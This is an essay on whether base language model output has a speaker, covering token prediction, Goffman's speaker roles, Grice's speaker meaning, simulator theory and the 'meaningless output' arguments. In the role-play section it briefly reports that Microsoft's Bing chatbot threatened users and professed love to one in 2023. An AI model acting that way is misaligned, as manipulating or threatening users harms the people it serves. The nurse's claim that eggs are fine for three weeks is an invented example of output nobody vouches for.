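# Whether Text Continued by a Base Language Model Has a Speaker

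## What a base model does with a document, and what it takes to be a speaker

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a document. By adding one predicted word after another, it can continue the document for pages. A *base model* has been trained only to make these predictions, using a very large body of human writing, and has had no later training to behave as an assistant. It will continue a news report as a news report, and a quarrel on a web forum by writing posts for everyone involved. Much of what it produces is in the first person, and philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether anybody says these sentences. They disagree partly about how the program works and partly about what counts as a speaker.

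### Predicting the next token

The unit that a model predicts is the *token*, a word or part of a word; punctuation marks count too. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the model as a conditional probability distribution,

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$$

where $w_1 \dots w_n$ is the *context*, all the tokens so far, and $w_{n+1}$ is the token to come. For any context the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. In training, developers run a neural network over the corpus and adjust it so as to make its prediction error as small as possible. Only the accuracy of the prediction counts. Whether a sentence was true when somebody wrote it does not enter into the calculation.

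A distribution is not yet a text. To get one, a further piece of software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer context. Engineers call this *sampling*, and the text that accumulates is a *continuation*. Given "Once upon a time", to take the example in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), the model might go on with a fierce dragon or with any of a myriad other things. The probability of a whole continuation $c_1 \dots c_k$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

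$$P(c_1 \dots c_k \mid w_1 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(c_i \mid w_1 \dots w_n, c_1 \dots c_{i-1})$$

According to Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, someone who gives a base model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the statistics of the vast public corpus of English. They are not asking who first walked on the Moon, even though the model's continuation, "Neil Armstrong", looks like an answer to that question. The same holds for "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" and for "Twinkle twinkle". The model performs the same operation each time, although "Neil Armstrong" matches a fact about the world, "the Shire" the plot of a novel, and "little star" only the wording of a rhyme.

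The same is true of opinions. Shanahan imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom some people revere and others revile in equal measure. A base model that continues "Boris Frump is a" might give the same probability to a compliment and to a crude insult. Either continuation would be one sample of how people write about Frump and wouldn't reveal the model's opinion of him.

Shanahan adds in a footnote that his "really" assumes no hidden metaphysical fact. He is asking whether we still want to apply a word to a thing once we know more about the thing. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he complains that readers took the earlier paper for a reductionist one, and repeats that he prefers questions about how words are or should be used. We can treat the question about speakers the same way, by asking whether anything still deserves the name once we understand the sampling loop.

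### The nurse and the eggs

Suppose a member of a cooking forum asks whether old eggs are safe to eat. Another member's username, marigold72, appears below the question, followed by a colon, and the page ends there. A base model receives this page as its context. The table shows three possible continuations. The thread, replies and probabilities are invented, and a real model would assign a tiny probability to each of an enormous number of continuations.

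| Continuation after the colon | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| "Float them in water and eat the ones that sink." | 0.5 |
| "I'm not risking it, and neither should you." | 0.3 |
| "I'm a nurse, and you're fine for three weeks." | 0.2 |

If "I'm" counts as a single token, the model's first prediction is 0.5 for "Float" and 0.5 for "I'm". If the draw gives "I'm", the software appends it and runs the model again. The model now predicts "not" with probability 0.6 and "a" with probability 0.4, which are 0.3 and 0.2 divided by the remaining 0.5. If the next draw gives "a", the rest of the nurse's sentence follows with certainty in this toy case, so the sentence's total probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, as in the table. In a hundred runs from the same colon, marigold72 would be the nurse about twenty times. In the other runs, marigold72 would be someone with a bowl of water or someone who throws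 old eggs away.

One of the twenty reads, "I'm a nurse, and you're fine for three weeks", and a reader could act on it. But marigold72, the supposed nurse, doesn't exist and never had a view about these eggs. That leaves the question of who said it.

The username and the colon make a reply by marigold72 probable. As Shanahan points out, a bare language model is not by itself a conversational agent, and a question followed directly by its answer may not be a very likely piece of text. The same two sentences become much more likely when they appear under the names Fred and Jane, as in a script, because the corpus contains so many plays and film scripts. But this format does not give the model a turn of its own in the conversation. If left running, the model could go on to write the asker's thanks and then a moderator's warning, each under its own username.

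Most people know language models as assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, describes how developers turn a base model into an assistant. They can make a rudimentary one without further training by writing the context as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the base model complete the Assistant's part. One early prompt of this sort put fourteen conversations, each with a helpful Assistant, before the user's request. In *post-training*, developers adjust the network's parameters to make helpful and accurate replies in the Assistant's turns more probable and harmful ones less so. In Shanahan's view, the result is still a model of the distribution of human language, though a slightly skewed one. For example, if the people who rate the replies favour political neutrality, the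 model describes Boris Frump as "a well-known politician".

An assistant has a name and a character that its makers worked on, so there is an obvious candidate for who is speaking, although Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant, as a character, from the network that generates its lines. There is no such candidate for the base model in the egg thread, where the model's own name does not appear.

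### Three jobs that a speaker does

In ordinary talk, one person usually fills every role that the word "speaker" covers, so the question of what it takes to be a speaker seldom comes up. In *Footing* (1979, reprinted in *Forms of Talk*, 1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles. The *animator* produces the words and is "the talking machine, a body engaged in acoustic activity". The *author* selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they say. Goffman called the three together the production format of an utterance.

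Different people often fill the roles that Goffman distinguishes. Someone who reads a prepared script aloud animates words they didn't write, and may hold none of the opinions in them. Goffman's neatest example is the simultaneous translation of a speech, in which the interpreter does the talking, the politician takes the position, and a speechwriter often wrote the original.

With the eggs, the animator is the easiest to find. Goffman had a moving mouth in mind, but he thought of the animator as a functional node in a communication system more than as a social role, and he let a loudspeaker or a telephone share the job. On that understanding the network and the sampling software can do it between them. (The network alone cannot, since all it returns is probabilities.)

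The author is harder to identify. The network assigned the nurse a probability of 0.4, a random draw picked her, and many people who once posted on forums supplied the turns of phrase. This counts as selecting the words if selecting only means determining which words appear, but if it means weighing a sentiment and finding words for it, then perhaps nobody selected them. Goffman was writing about people, so he had no need to choose between these two meanings.

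A real marigold72 would have been the principal, because she would have vouched for the advice and other members could have held it against her if the asker fell ill. Nobody is the principal here. An engineer who samples the line to test the model has not vouched for the advice about the eggs, though someone who pasted it into a live forum under their own account would have. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) applies Goffman's scheme, with "author" renamed "designer", to a similar practical question, who answers for a scholarly paper that an AI system helped to create.

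Goffman also observed that when people say "I", the pronoun picks out a *figure*, a character in the statement who may be more or less close to the person now talking. A speaker can also quote someone else, including that person's "I". *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyzes a transcript in which a woman called Ann tells a story and quotes her husband, Don. Both are speakers of the quoted words, Ann as their animator and Don as their author, who has to answer for them. The egg thread resembles Don's half of the exchange, since it has an embedded "I", a nurse with an opinion, but apparently no one in Ann's position telling the story.

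### Meaning something by it

Goffman distinguished the jobs but did not say what has to go on in a person who means what they say. The philosopher Paul Grice had tried to in *Meaning* (1957). He first set aside a use of "mean" that needs no speaker. Spots mean measles, and if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean it. By contrast, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and they still mean that even if the conductor has miscounted, because the conductor meant something by them. Grice called the first kind of meaning *natural* and the second *nonnatural*, and he wanted to know what the conductor contributes to the second.

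Meaning something takes more than intending to make somebody believe it. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B has not *meant* by it that B is the murderer. It is also not enough for the audience to recognize the intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt wants her to see that he wants this, but the head would have convinced her on its own. Grice concluded that recognizing the intention must help produce the belief, and he illustrated this by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If you show Mr. X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs. X, he will suspect an affair regardless of why he thinks you showed it to him. A drawing of the same scene will persuade him only if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something, and not as a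 doodle.

On Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in an audience through their recognition of that intention. This is a *communicative intention*, and what the speaker conveys through it is *speaker meaning*. It need not involve a conscious plan. Grice said he did not want to fill our talking life "with armies of complicated psychological occurrences".

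*Word meaning* is what a sentence means in its language, whoever utters it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes the distinction between word meaning and speaker meaning as the basic idea of Grice's theory. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, Anne says "I know where the keys are." Usually she means just that. If she says it to a guest who has drunk too much wine and is looking for his keys, she may mean that he is not driving home, though the word meaning of her sentence is the same. Grice was inclined to think speaker meaning more fundamental, so that words have their standing meanings because of what people mean by them on particular occasions, but he knew this was controversial.

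The word meaning of the nurse's line is clear. Anyone who reads English can understand it and could check whether the eggs will keep. Speaker meaning requires somebody with an intention towards the person who asked. A human nurse would mention her job because she wants the asker to stop worrying, and to stop because he sees that she, who ought to know, is telling him so. The job also appears in the sampled line, but it is not obvious that anyone had a reason for mentioning it.

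The line may also mean something in the way that spots mean measles. If a well-trained model often writes an answer from a self-described nurse after that colon, this is some evidence that people who call themselves nurses often answer such questions. A researcher could learn this from the output without supposing that anyone had told her anything. Shanahan thinks that people who prompt a base model are asking for something close to this.

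Grice noticed a case that his account did not quite fit. He held that a thing means something nonnaturally, roughly, when somebody meant something by it. Yet a traffic light's change to red means that the traffic is to stop, and it would be very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the Corporation, meant this by the change. He still thought that the light involved "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". The nurse's sentence resembles the red light in that a mechanism produced it, and no one need have been paying attention at the time. But it is easy to identify the intention behind the light, which is that the Corporation wanted drivers to stop, whereas nobody, as far as one can tell, wanted this asker to eat the eggs.

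The question of who said the eggs were fine has four main answers. The first is that the model is a *simulator* and the nurse is a *simulacrum*, one of the many characters it can generate, while the model itself is none of the speakers it simulates. The second is that the line is linguistic form, words arranged in the patterns of English, and nobody means anything by it. The third is that the speaker is the nurse, the character the text depicts as talking. The fourth is that there is a real speaker behind the text, either something in the network or a human being.

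## The view that the model simulates many authors and speaks as none

marigold72 reassures the asker in some runs of the egg thread and warns them off in others. According to the first of the four answers, this variation is the main clue that the network produces speakers but is not one itself. The pseudonymous writer janus set out this view in 2022 as *simulator theory*, and Shanahan and colleagues built their account of role play on it the following year.

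### A law for text

Writers on AI safety used to classify hypothetical AI systems by purpose. An agent pursues a goal, an oracle gives true answers, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does one job. Janus argued that a base model is none of these. A base model continuing a forum page has to write what forum members would write, including their mistakes, whereas an oracle would call the eggs unsafe if they were. It also lacks an agent's steady goal. If the thread turns into a quarrel, it writes both sides, whichever one is winning.

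Janus's alternative starts from the training. For each prediction, the training software computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. Suppose that after "I'm", in threads like this one, people continue with "not" 60 per cent of the time and with "a" the other 40. If the network gives "not" the probability $p$, its average penalty is

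$$-0.6\,\ln p - 0.4\,\ln(1-p)$$

This average is lowest at $p = 0.6$, at about 0.67. For a network with $p = 0.9$, it would be about 0.98. So training favours a network that reproduces the proportions in which people give the two replies over one that sides with the more common reply. Janus called this the *simulation objective*, which is to match, one step at a time, the probabilities with which the training text continues. The better the match, the harder it is to distinguish sampled continuations from real documents with any statistical test.

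The penalty also doesn't depend on consequences. In this kind of training, the network predicts each token of a page that somebody already wrote. It never writes a page and gets scored on the effects. A forum member who tells people that old eggs are fine may care whether anyone falls ill, but nothing in the training gives the network a stake in that.

Janus compared the trained network to a law of physics. A physical law determines what follows from the current state of things, or how probable each outcome is. Here the state is the text so far, the network supplies the law, and each sampled token moves the text on by one step. When one student passes an exam and another fails, we attribute the results to the students, not to the physical laws that govern them both. Janus thought that people confuse the two when they say that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, got a question wrong. In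 Janus's view, the wrong answer came from a *simulacrum*, a character or process in the text, and a different context might have produced one that got it right. The *simulator* is the law, which is the same for every document.

The simulacra in the egg thread include marigold72, the asker and the moderator, and also things without minds, such as the forum's clock, which stamps each post with a later time than the last. The simulacra come and go with the text. If the page moves on to a recipe for meringues, marigold72 is gone, but the network's parameters haven't changed.

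The comparison fails for knowledge, as janus warned. A student's knowledge of the course is in her head, so it belongs to the thing that obeys the law, not to the law. But nothing earlier in the thread indicates how long eggs keep. When the nurse says three weeks, the figure comes from the network's parameters, which are the law in this comparison. We therefore can't attribute all of the nurse's apparent knowledge to the nurse and none to the network.

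### Characters with any goal

According to the *orthogonality thesis* in AI research, an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any goal. Janus added the premise that a model can in principle predict agents, and derived the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents who pursue any goal, well or badly. The model's power sets an upper limit on how capable these agents can be, but no lower limit.

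Suppose a troll who would enjoy making the asker ill joins the egg thread. To predict such threads well, a network has to write the troll as convincingly as the nurse. It may write cunning bad advice for him and then have a moderator ban him, because forum threads often go this way. The troll's malice and the nurse's kindness are therefore not evidence that the network has either trait. For the same reason, the characters can't show that the network has no goals. Janus assumed for the thesis that training had worked as intended and left a network that only predicts. Anyone who suspects a hidden role-player behind the characters will reject that assumption.

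The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar view soon after GPT-3 appeared. In a passage that janus later quoted, from the 2020 collection *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, he wrote that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent, since it seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. He thought it was "more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents", or perhaps an engine that could drive many agents. He suggested that the systems it drives may be the ones to assess for agency and consciousness.

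### Role play without a settled part

Shanahan and colleagues wanted to keep using words like "believes" and "wants" about these systems without meaning them literally, so they treated what the system writes as *role play*. Although they discuss conversation throughout, they say their focus is the base model. They imagine a base model continuing a scripted dialogue as one of its characters would.

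They immediately qualify the metaphor. Someone who plays Hamlet has read the play and knows who Hamlet is before the curtain goes up. A language model has no part fixed in advance, so Shanahan and colleagues think an improviser is a better comparison. Even an improviser plays one person at a time, however, and they go on to describe the model as maintaining a *superposition* of simulacra, a spread of probability over all the characters who would fit the text so far. In symbols, the idea comes to this:

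$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n) = \sum_s P(s \mid w_1 \dots w_n)\, P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n, s)$$

Here $s$ ranges over possible characters. The first factor is the probability that $s$ is the one writing, and the second is the probability that $s$ would write this token next. In the egg thread, the token "I'm" rules out the person with the bowl of water, and "a" then leaves only the nurse. In a real thread the possibilities would never narrow to one person, because countless different nurses, careful and careless, could have written the same line. The word "superposition" comes from quantum mechanics, but the formula uses only ordinary conditional probability.

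The formula doesn't show that the network works this way inside, because one can divide the same token probabilities among characters in many ways, or not divide them at all. Shanahan and colleagues offer a vocabulary for the system's behaviour. They do not mean to imply that the network explicitly represents simulacra, in superposition or otherwise, and they see no need to take a stand on whether it does.

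Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show why they prefer superposition to a single role. A human player asks the model to think of an object without naming it. Another human would settle on something, such as a teaspoon, and answer every question with it in mind. The model only writes that it is ready, and no object appears in the text. It then answers that the object is not alive, is not bigger than a car, and is found in a kitchen. Each answer is consistent with the earlier ones and rules out more objects, but a kettle and an egg timer both still fit. When the human gives up and asks what the object was, the model names a kettle. The human then has the software discard that reply and sample another from the same context, and this time the model names an egg timer. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this could not happen if the model had thought of a particular object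 at the start.

Shanahan and colleagues describe the game with an assistant, ChatGPT, as the opponent, but don't report how often the object changes when the last reply is redrawn. The count matters because if ninety-nine redraws in a hundred named a kettle, it would be odd to insist that nothing had been settled. Researchers have since tried to measure how far models settle on an author in the same sense. In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues also mention that the model can easily be made to commit itself by having it record the object in a monologue hidden from the player. If it writes down "teaspoon", its later answers depend on that word and a redraw of the last reply will normally give a teaspoon again, but the commitment is then in the text.

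Shanahan and colleagues think a role is like the secret object, in that the model never commits to one. They therefore reject the popular idea that a chatbot reveals the base model's true character when it misbehaves, as the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine did in February 2023 when it threatened users and professed love to one of them. They argue that a corpus full of human behaviour, good and bad, can support disagreeable characters as well as pleasant ones. An unpleasant character is one more role, and there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". They use "simulator" to mean the network together with the sampling software and the user interface, and they deny that the simulator has beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions".

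### From many positions to none

In the same collection as Chalmers, Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a plain example of GPT-3 changing positions. GPT-3 continues as whichever person the context introduces, so it writes favourably about science as Sarah, who likes science, and against it as Bob, who thinks science is all nonsense. Askell concluded that the model lacks a coherent identity or belief state across contexts. A forum post, *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, compares asking what GPT-3 believes to asking what a library believes. A library can hold two books that contradict each other without being inconsistent itself, because it only stores them.

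These examples support an argument that runs as follows.

1. Whoever speaks in a text holds the position it expresses, at least in the sense of standing behind it.
2. The same network, with the same parameters, produces texts that express incompatible positions as the context changes.
3. The network cannot stand behind all of these positions, and nothing marks out one of them as its own.
4. So the network stands behind none of them, and it is not the speaker in any of the texts.

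The first premise is about the role that Goffman called the principal. Liars satisfy it, because they are answerable for what they tell people even though they don't believe it. Interpreters and actors don't, yet they plainly talk. So the argument can show at most that the network isn't the principal. It could still be part of the animator, and perhaps the author. The third premise would fail if some opinion or manner appeared in a model's continuations no matter whose name was on the page.

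The network's parameters don't change between Sarah's page and Bob's, and the same network can produce both at the same moment on different computers. These facts count against the idea that the network holds each position in turn, as a woman might admire science at twenty and despise it at sixty. If anything holds Sarah's opinion for the length of her page, it is something narrower than the network, such as the particular run of the program that produces the page.

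The premises are evidence against one speaker who runs through every continuation, but they don't support the stronger conclusion that nobody speaks in these texts at all. Sarah's page and Bob's page might each have a speaker of their own. Similarly, if a telephone carries a chemist's praise of science in the morning and her neighbour's scorn for it in the afternoon, we can infer that the opinions aren't the telephone's, but not that nobody was on the line.

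The twenty-questions argument is stronger here, because the context stays the same. If we sample the reply several times from the colon after marigold72's name, the same page yields both reassurance and warning. If we could repeatedly rewind a woman by one minute, and she sometimes called the eggs safe and sometimes dangerous, we would doubt that she had a view before she spoke. We would have less reason to doubt that she had one afterwards if she went on to defend what she had said. Likewise, the varying replies show that nothing had fixed marigold72's opinion at the colon. Once her reply is part of the context, though, her later posts will probably agree with it, and resampling them will mostly produce the same opinion. The argument is therefore strong against a speaker who existed before the first word, but much weaker against one who comes into being with the text.

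### People have more than one voice too

People also change voices, and we still count them as speakers. Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, mentions improvised acting, code-switching (changing language or manner to suit the company) and dissociative identity disorder, in which several characters may speak through one body. She invites readers to order a coffee in the words someone else would use and ask who is speaking. She also suggests that people may predict themselves as they predict other people, so that talking is predicting what you will say and then saying it. This would explain why people who act against their own attitudes often change those attitudes to match. On Kind's view, a base model that writes "I'm a nurse", and so makes marigold72 a nurse, is doing something people also do.

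Her coffee example also suggests a reply. Whoever's words she used, the customer has to pay, and she has to take the coffee back if it is wrong. Kind grants that people have far less freedom than a language model does. Their emotions and habits of thought constrain them, and someone of average intellect can't just decide to talk like a genius. She attributes many of these limits to something like a shortage of training data rather than to a deeply fixed character. A simulator theorist can accept this, because the argument doesn't require a deep and fixed human self. It requires only something that persists through the changes of voice and is responsible for what was said in each, and in ordinary life a living body with its memories meets that requirement well enough. The network also persists from Sarah's page to Bob's, but it is responsible for neither. Kind's examples do rule out a cruder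 version of the argument, in which a change of voice would be enough to show that nobody was speaking.

### Objections to the word "simulator"

Some critics accept most of what simulator theorists say about prediction but think "simulator" is the wrong word, because it suggests that the network contains a small working copy of the writer and runs it forward to predict what he will write. Training doesn't require such a copy, and for some texts it could hardly help. For example, cryptographers use functions that turn a message into a short string called a *hash*, from which it is practically impossible to recover the message. Someone who posts a hash followed by the original message computed the hash from the message. The model has to predict the message from the hash, and a perfect imitation of the person's reasoning would be no use, because the person never had to solve that problem. Even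 for an ordinary sum, the network may use any shortcut that lowers its error, whether or not the writer did the sum that way.

Defenders of the theory answer that it has always applied the word "simulation" to the growing text, not to how the network computes a single token. Each new token is one step in the simulation, and characters can appear and persist over many steps. Similarly, we call a program's output a simulated storm even if the program forecasts it from patterns in past weather, without working through the physics of the air.

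This seems right as a reading of janus, but it limits what the theory can tell us about speakers. If the theory describes only how the text unfolds, we can't use it to find out what the network has or lacks inside. Shanahan and colleagues decline to say whether the network represents its characters, yet they state flatly that the simulator has no beliefs or goals. That claim also depends on what is inside the network, unless having a belief is purely a matter of outward behaviour. The inconsistent behaviour of Sarah and Bob only partly supports the claim, since a novelist could write both characters and have firm opinions about science herself.

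Other critics find the theory empty because it explains why a model wrote that the eggs were fine by saying that it was simulating someone who would write that. The theory is no help in explaining a single sentence, but it is more useful for predicting what happens when the context changes. To anticipate a base model, one should ask what kind of page this is and who would have written it, and not take a single bad answer as the measure of what the network can do. This advice would not suit every AI system. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play board games by trying to win them. Given the first twenty moves of a chess game by Magnus Carlsen, it would look for the best move, whereas a model trained to predict human games would look for the move Carlsen would make.

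The advice also has limits, because a large network has absorbed more facts than any one person knows, so the most plausible human author of a page is sometimes a poor guide to what the network could write. The theory doesn't imply that a network can never outdo the people it learned from, though some readers have drawn that conclusion. Under the prediction orthogonality thesis, the model's power limits how capable its characters can be, and janus did not think the most capable writer in the corpus set that limit.

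### How the view has changed since 2023

In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues wrote that there was "no-one at home" behind a chatbot's talk of its own survival. Shanahan's later papers are less definite. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he asks whether conversational agents could ever count as conscious despite being "mere" simulacra of human behaviour (the quotation marks are his). At the end of 2024, he still recommended the role-play framing as a way to use human language about these systems "with a degree of impunity".

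In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) considers what "I" refers to when an assistant uses it. It could refer to the trained network as an abstract object, or to the process running on the hardware, which may be serving many people at once. It could also refer to the instance serving one user, or to a single conversation. Shanahan finds that the answer varies from sentence to sentence. An assistant that has made a mistake may write that it is still learning and that the exchange will help it improve. At best, the exchange will help train some later version, so this "I" must refer to something beyond the conversation. But if the user quotes a remark from another window and the assistant denies having made it, "I" makes sense only if it refers to something confined to the present conversation. He describes the selves that belong to a single conversation as "flickering"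 into being with each exchange and lying dormant in between.

Shanahan finds none of these candidates satisfactory. A self that lasts for one conversation would consist of a transcript and a program, and anyone can edit the transcript, merge it with another or give it to a different model to continue. He now thinks that there is no hidden fact about what "I" refers to, and that people will have to agree on ways of talking about such systems. In 2023 he might have concluded instead that "I" refers to nobody. He is writing about dialogue agents, but his point about transcripts applies equally to the egg thread. A second network could write marigold72's next post, and readers might never notice the change, so if she is a speaker at all, she isn't tied to the network that wrote her first line.

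Chalmers has also changed his view, at least about assistants. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, a post that discusses the persona selection model, reports a debate in which he argued that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, "realizes" the Assistant character rather than role-playing it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked what the model was then doing when it completed a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth as 1917. It would be odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy. If the Assistant is different, something must have set it apart from the other characters, and Lindsey thought much of the evidence counted against the idea that post-training had done this.

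*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* is sympathetic to the simulator picture but argues that playing the Assistant differs from playing a character such as Kennedy. The real Kennedy could telephone his wife or sign a cheque. If a model playing Kennedy could act on the world and receive the results, it would soon encounter things that didn't fit the role, such as its own fluency in every common programming language. A model playing the Assistant would find the users and computer files it expected, so the Assistant is a more accurate model of what is producing the text. One reader objected in a comment that the network could represent all these facts about itself without identifying with any of the characters it writes.

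None of this helps marigold72 much, because a base model continuing a forum page gets back only the tokens already sampled, and nothing from the world. If she claims to be a nurse, no patient or employer will contradict her unless the model writes one into the thread. Her claim is only as secure as the rival claims the same network would have given her in another run. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* allows that large base models now learn a good deal about language models from their training text, and that some self-awareness may arise even before post-training, but it adds that the implications are often not salient to them.

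## The view that the text is form without meaning

Simulator theorists deny that the network is the nurse, but they still describe the nurse as someone with a job and an opinion about eggs. On the second answer, there is no opinion. The reply in the egg thread has the form of advice, but any meaning the asker finds in it comes from the asker. Two linguists argued for a version of this view from a theory about how people learn language. Two literary critics reached a more radical version forty years before ChatGPT, by imagining a poem on a beach.

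### What form leaves out

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a file or the movements of a signer's hands. Meaning links a form to something outside language. They write it as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

which is a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intention that someone can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to get from $e$ back to $i$. A further relation, $C \subseteq E \times S$, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning $s$, or word meaning. Someone who hears "Open the window!" starts from the conventional meaning and works out the speaker's purpose from what she knows about the speaker and the room. Both relations reach outside language, because the purpose concerns a real window and the conventional meaning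 has to come with some way of checking it against the world.

The argument is then short.

1. To learn what a language means is to learn how its forms pair with intentions, or at least with conventional meanings.
2. A model that trains only on predicting text receives the forms and never the other half of any pair.
3. Forms alone do not carry enough information to recover the pairs.
4. So such a model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

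Most of the dispute is about whether forms really carry so little, and Bender and Koller defend the claim with two examples. In the first, someone trains a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever showing it what a program does, and then asks it to run one. In the second, they train it on English text and a large set of unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then ask how many dogs in a certain picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are ridiculous, but they think this supports their claim, because anyone who knew what the code or the question meant could pass.

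Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use these only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. This reply seems weak. The expected result in a unit test is one of the tokens the model has to predict, and to predict it reliably the model must get the program's result right, whether or not anybody has explained what unit tests are for. The photographs support their case better, because no amount of text about dogs will show which dogs are in a particular picture.

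### The octopus on the cable

In their best-known example, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. He starts with no English, but he is very good at statistics, and in time he can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. He has never seen the things they write about and couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects. One day, out of loneliness, he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

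This works while they exchange trivial news, because small talk only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. O can't build one, but the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that, and A may well accept it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer, and A would realize he isn't B if the bear didn't kill her first.

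Bender and Koller put A's question about the bear to GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it continued, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models do much better, and the prediction that the octopus must eventually give himself away now looks weaker. Bender and Koller thought that he would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to say. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, draws the opposite conclusion from the limits of memory. A model is too small to memorize more than a fraction of its training text, so it has to predict the rest, and Søgaard argues that predicting it well requires some grasp of meaning, for example that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle.

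But better models don't affect what Bender and Koller say about A. A took "Cool idea, great job!" as praise for her catapult because people who send English sentences usually intend something by them, and she assumed that this sender did too. On their account, all of the reply's meaning came from A. The asker in the egg thread would likewise be supplying the meaning of the nurse's words.

The octopus has a better claim to be a speaker than a base model does, because he is lonely and wants A to believe that B is still there. But his plan, like that of Grice's man with the handkerchief, works only if it goes unrecognized. So he doesn't *mean* by his telegram that B is there, and he certainly doesn't mean that the catapult is a good idea. In the egg thread, there isn't even someone with a motive like the octopus's to explain why the reply appeared.

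### Meaning supplied by the reader

Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues generalized the point about A in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Their "stochastic parrot" is a language model that strings together forms from its training text according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. They argue that readers find the result coherent because they are used to looking for someone's intention behind words. If one side of an exchange has no meaning, they write, the other side's comprehension is "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language". Stone and Stojnić quote this passage in order to dispute it in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026).

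Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give this view a fuller philosophical defence. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In one of their examples, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her hearers had good reason to choose the other.

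They find the same dependence in pronouns and in words like "tall", and extend it to all words. Any string of marks could belong to endlessly many languages, so somebody's beliefs and intentions have to determine which language it is in. Those beliefs and intentions needn't be conscious. Sita doesn't have to think about the conventions of English, as long as her concept of the flying animal led her to say "bat".

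According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nothing in a language model could do this job. The network processes numbers that stand for tokens, and the same kind of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, with nothing in it to distinguish one kind of data from another. It also produces words differently from a person. Sita may hesitate between several wordings, but they all express the same belief. In the egg thread, the sampling software picked at random between "not" and "a", which led to opposite advice.

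This leaves the meaning of some of the advice unsettled. The nurse's three weeks could run from the day the hen laid the eggs or from the day the asker bought them. A human nurse could have told us which she meant, but on this view there is no fact to find out. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give such a line an *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker of English produced it. The pretence is often worthwhile. Someone who asks a chatbot about flying mammals and gets an answer about "bats" will assume the word refers to the animal, because otherwise the answer would be absurd, and may learn something true.

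Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case depends on the claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true only of the initial vector. As Stone and Stojnić explain, the network then recomputes the vector using the surrounding text, so "racket" gets a different vector near "tennis" than near "din", and there is good evidence that these vectors track the senses of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still answer that a vector for one sense of "racket" is not a thought about rackets.

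### The poem on the beach

The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels had gone further in their essay "Against Theory" (1982). They imagine someone walking along a beach who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal" written in the sand. The walker can read it without wondering who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and recedes, leaving the second stanza below the first. Now the walker needs an explanation. If the sea is alive or Wordsworth's ghost is at work, the walker can go on reading. But the marks may instead be an accident of erosion. Knapp and Michaels argue that if the walker settles on erosion, the marks will only *resemble* words, and the walker will no longer think of them as a poem that happens to lack an author.

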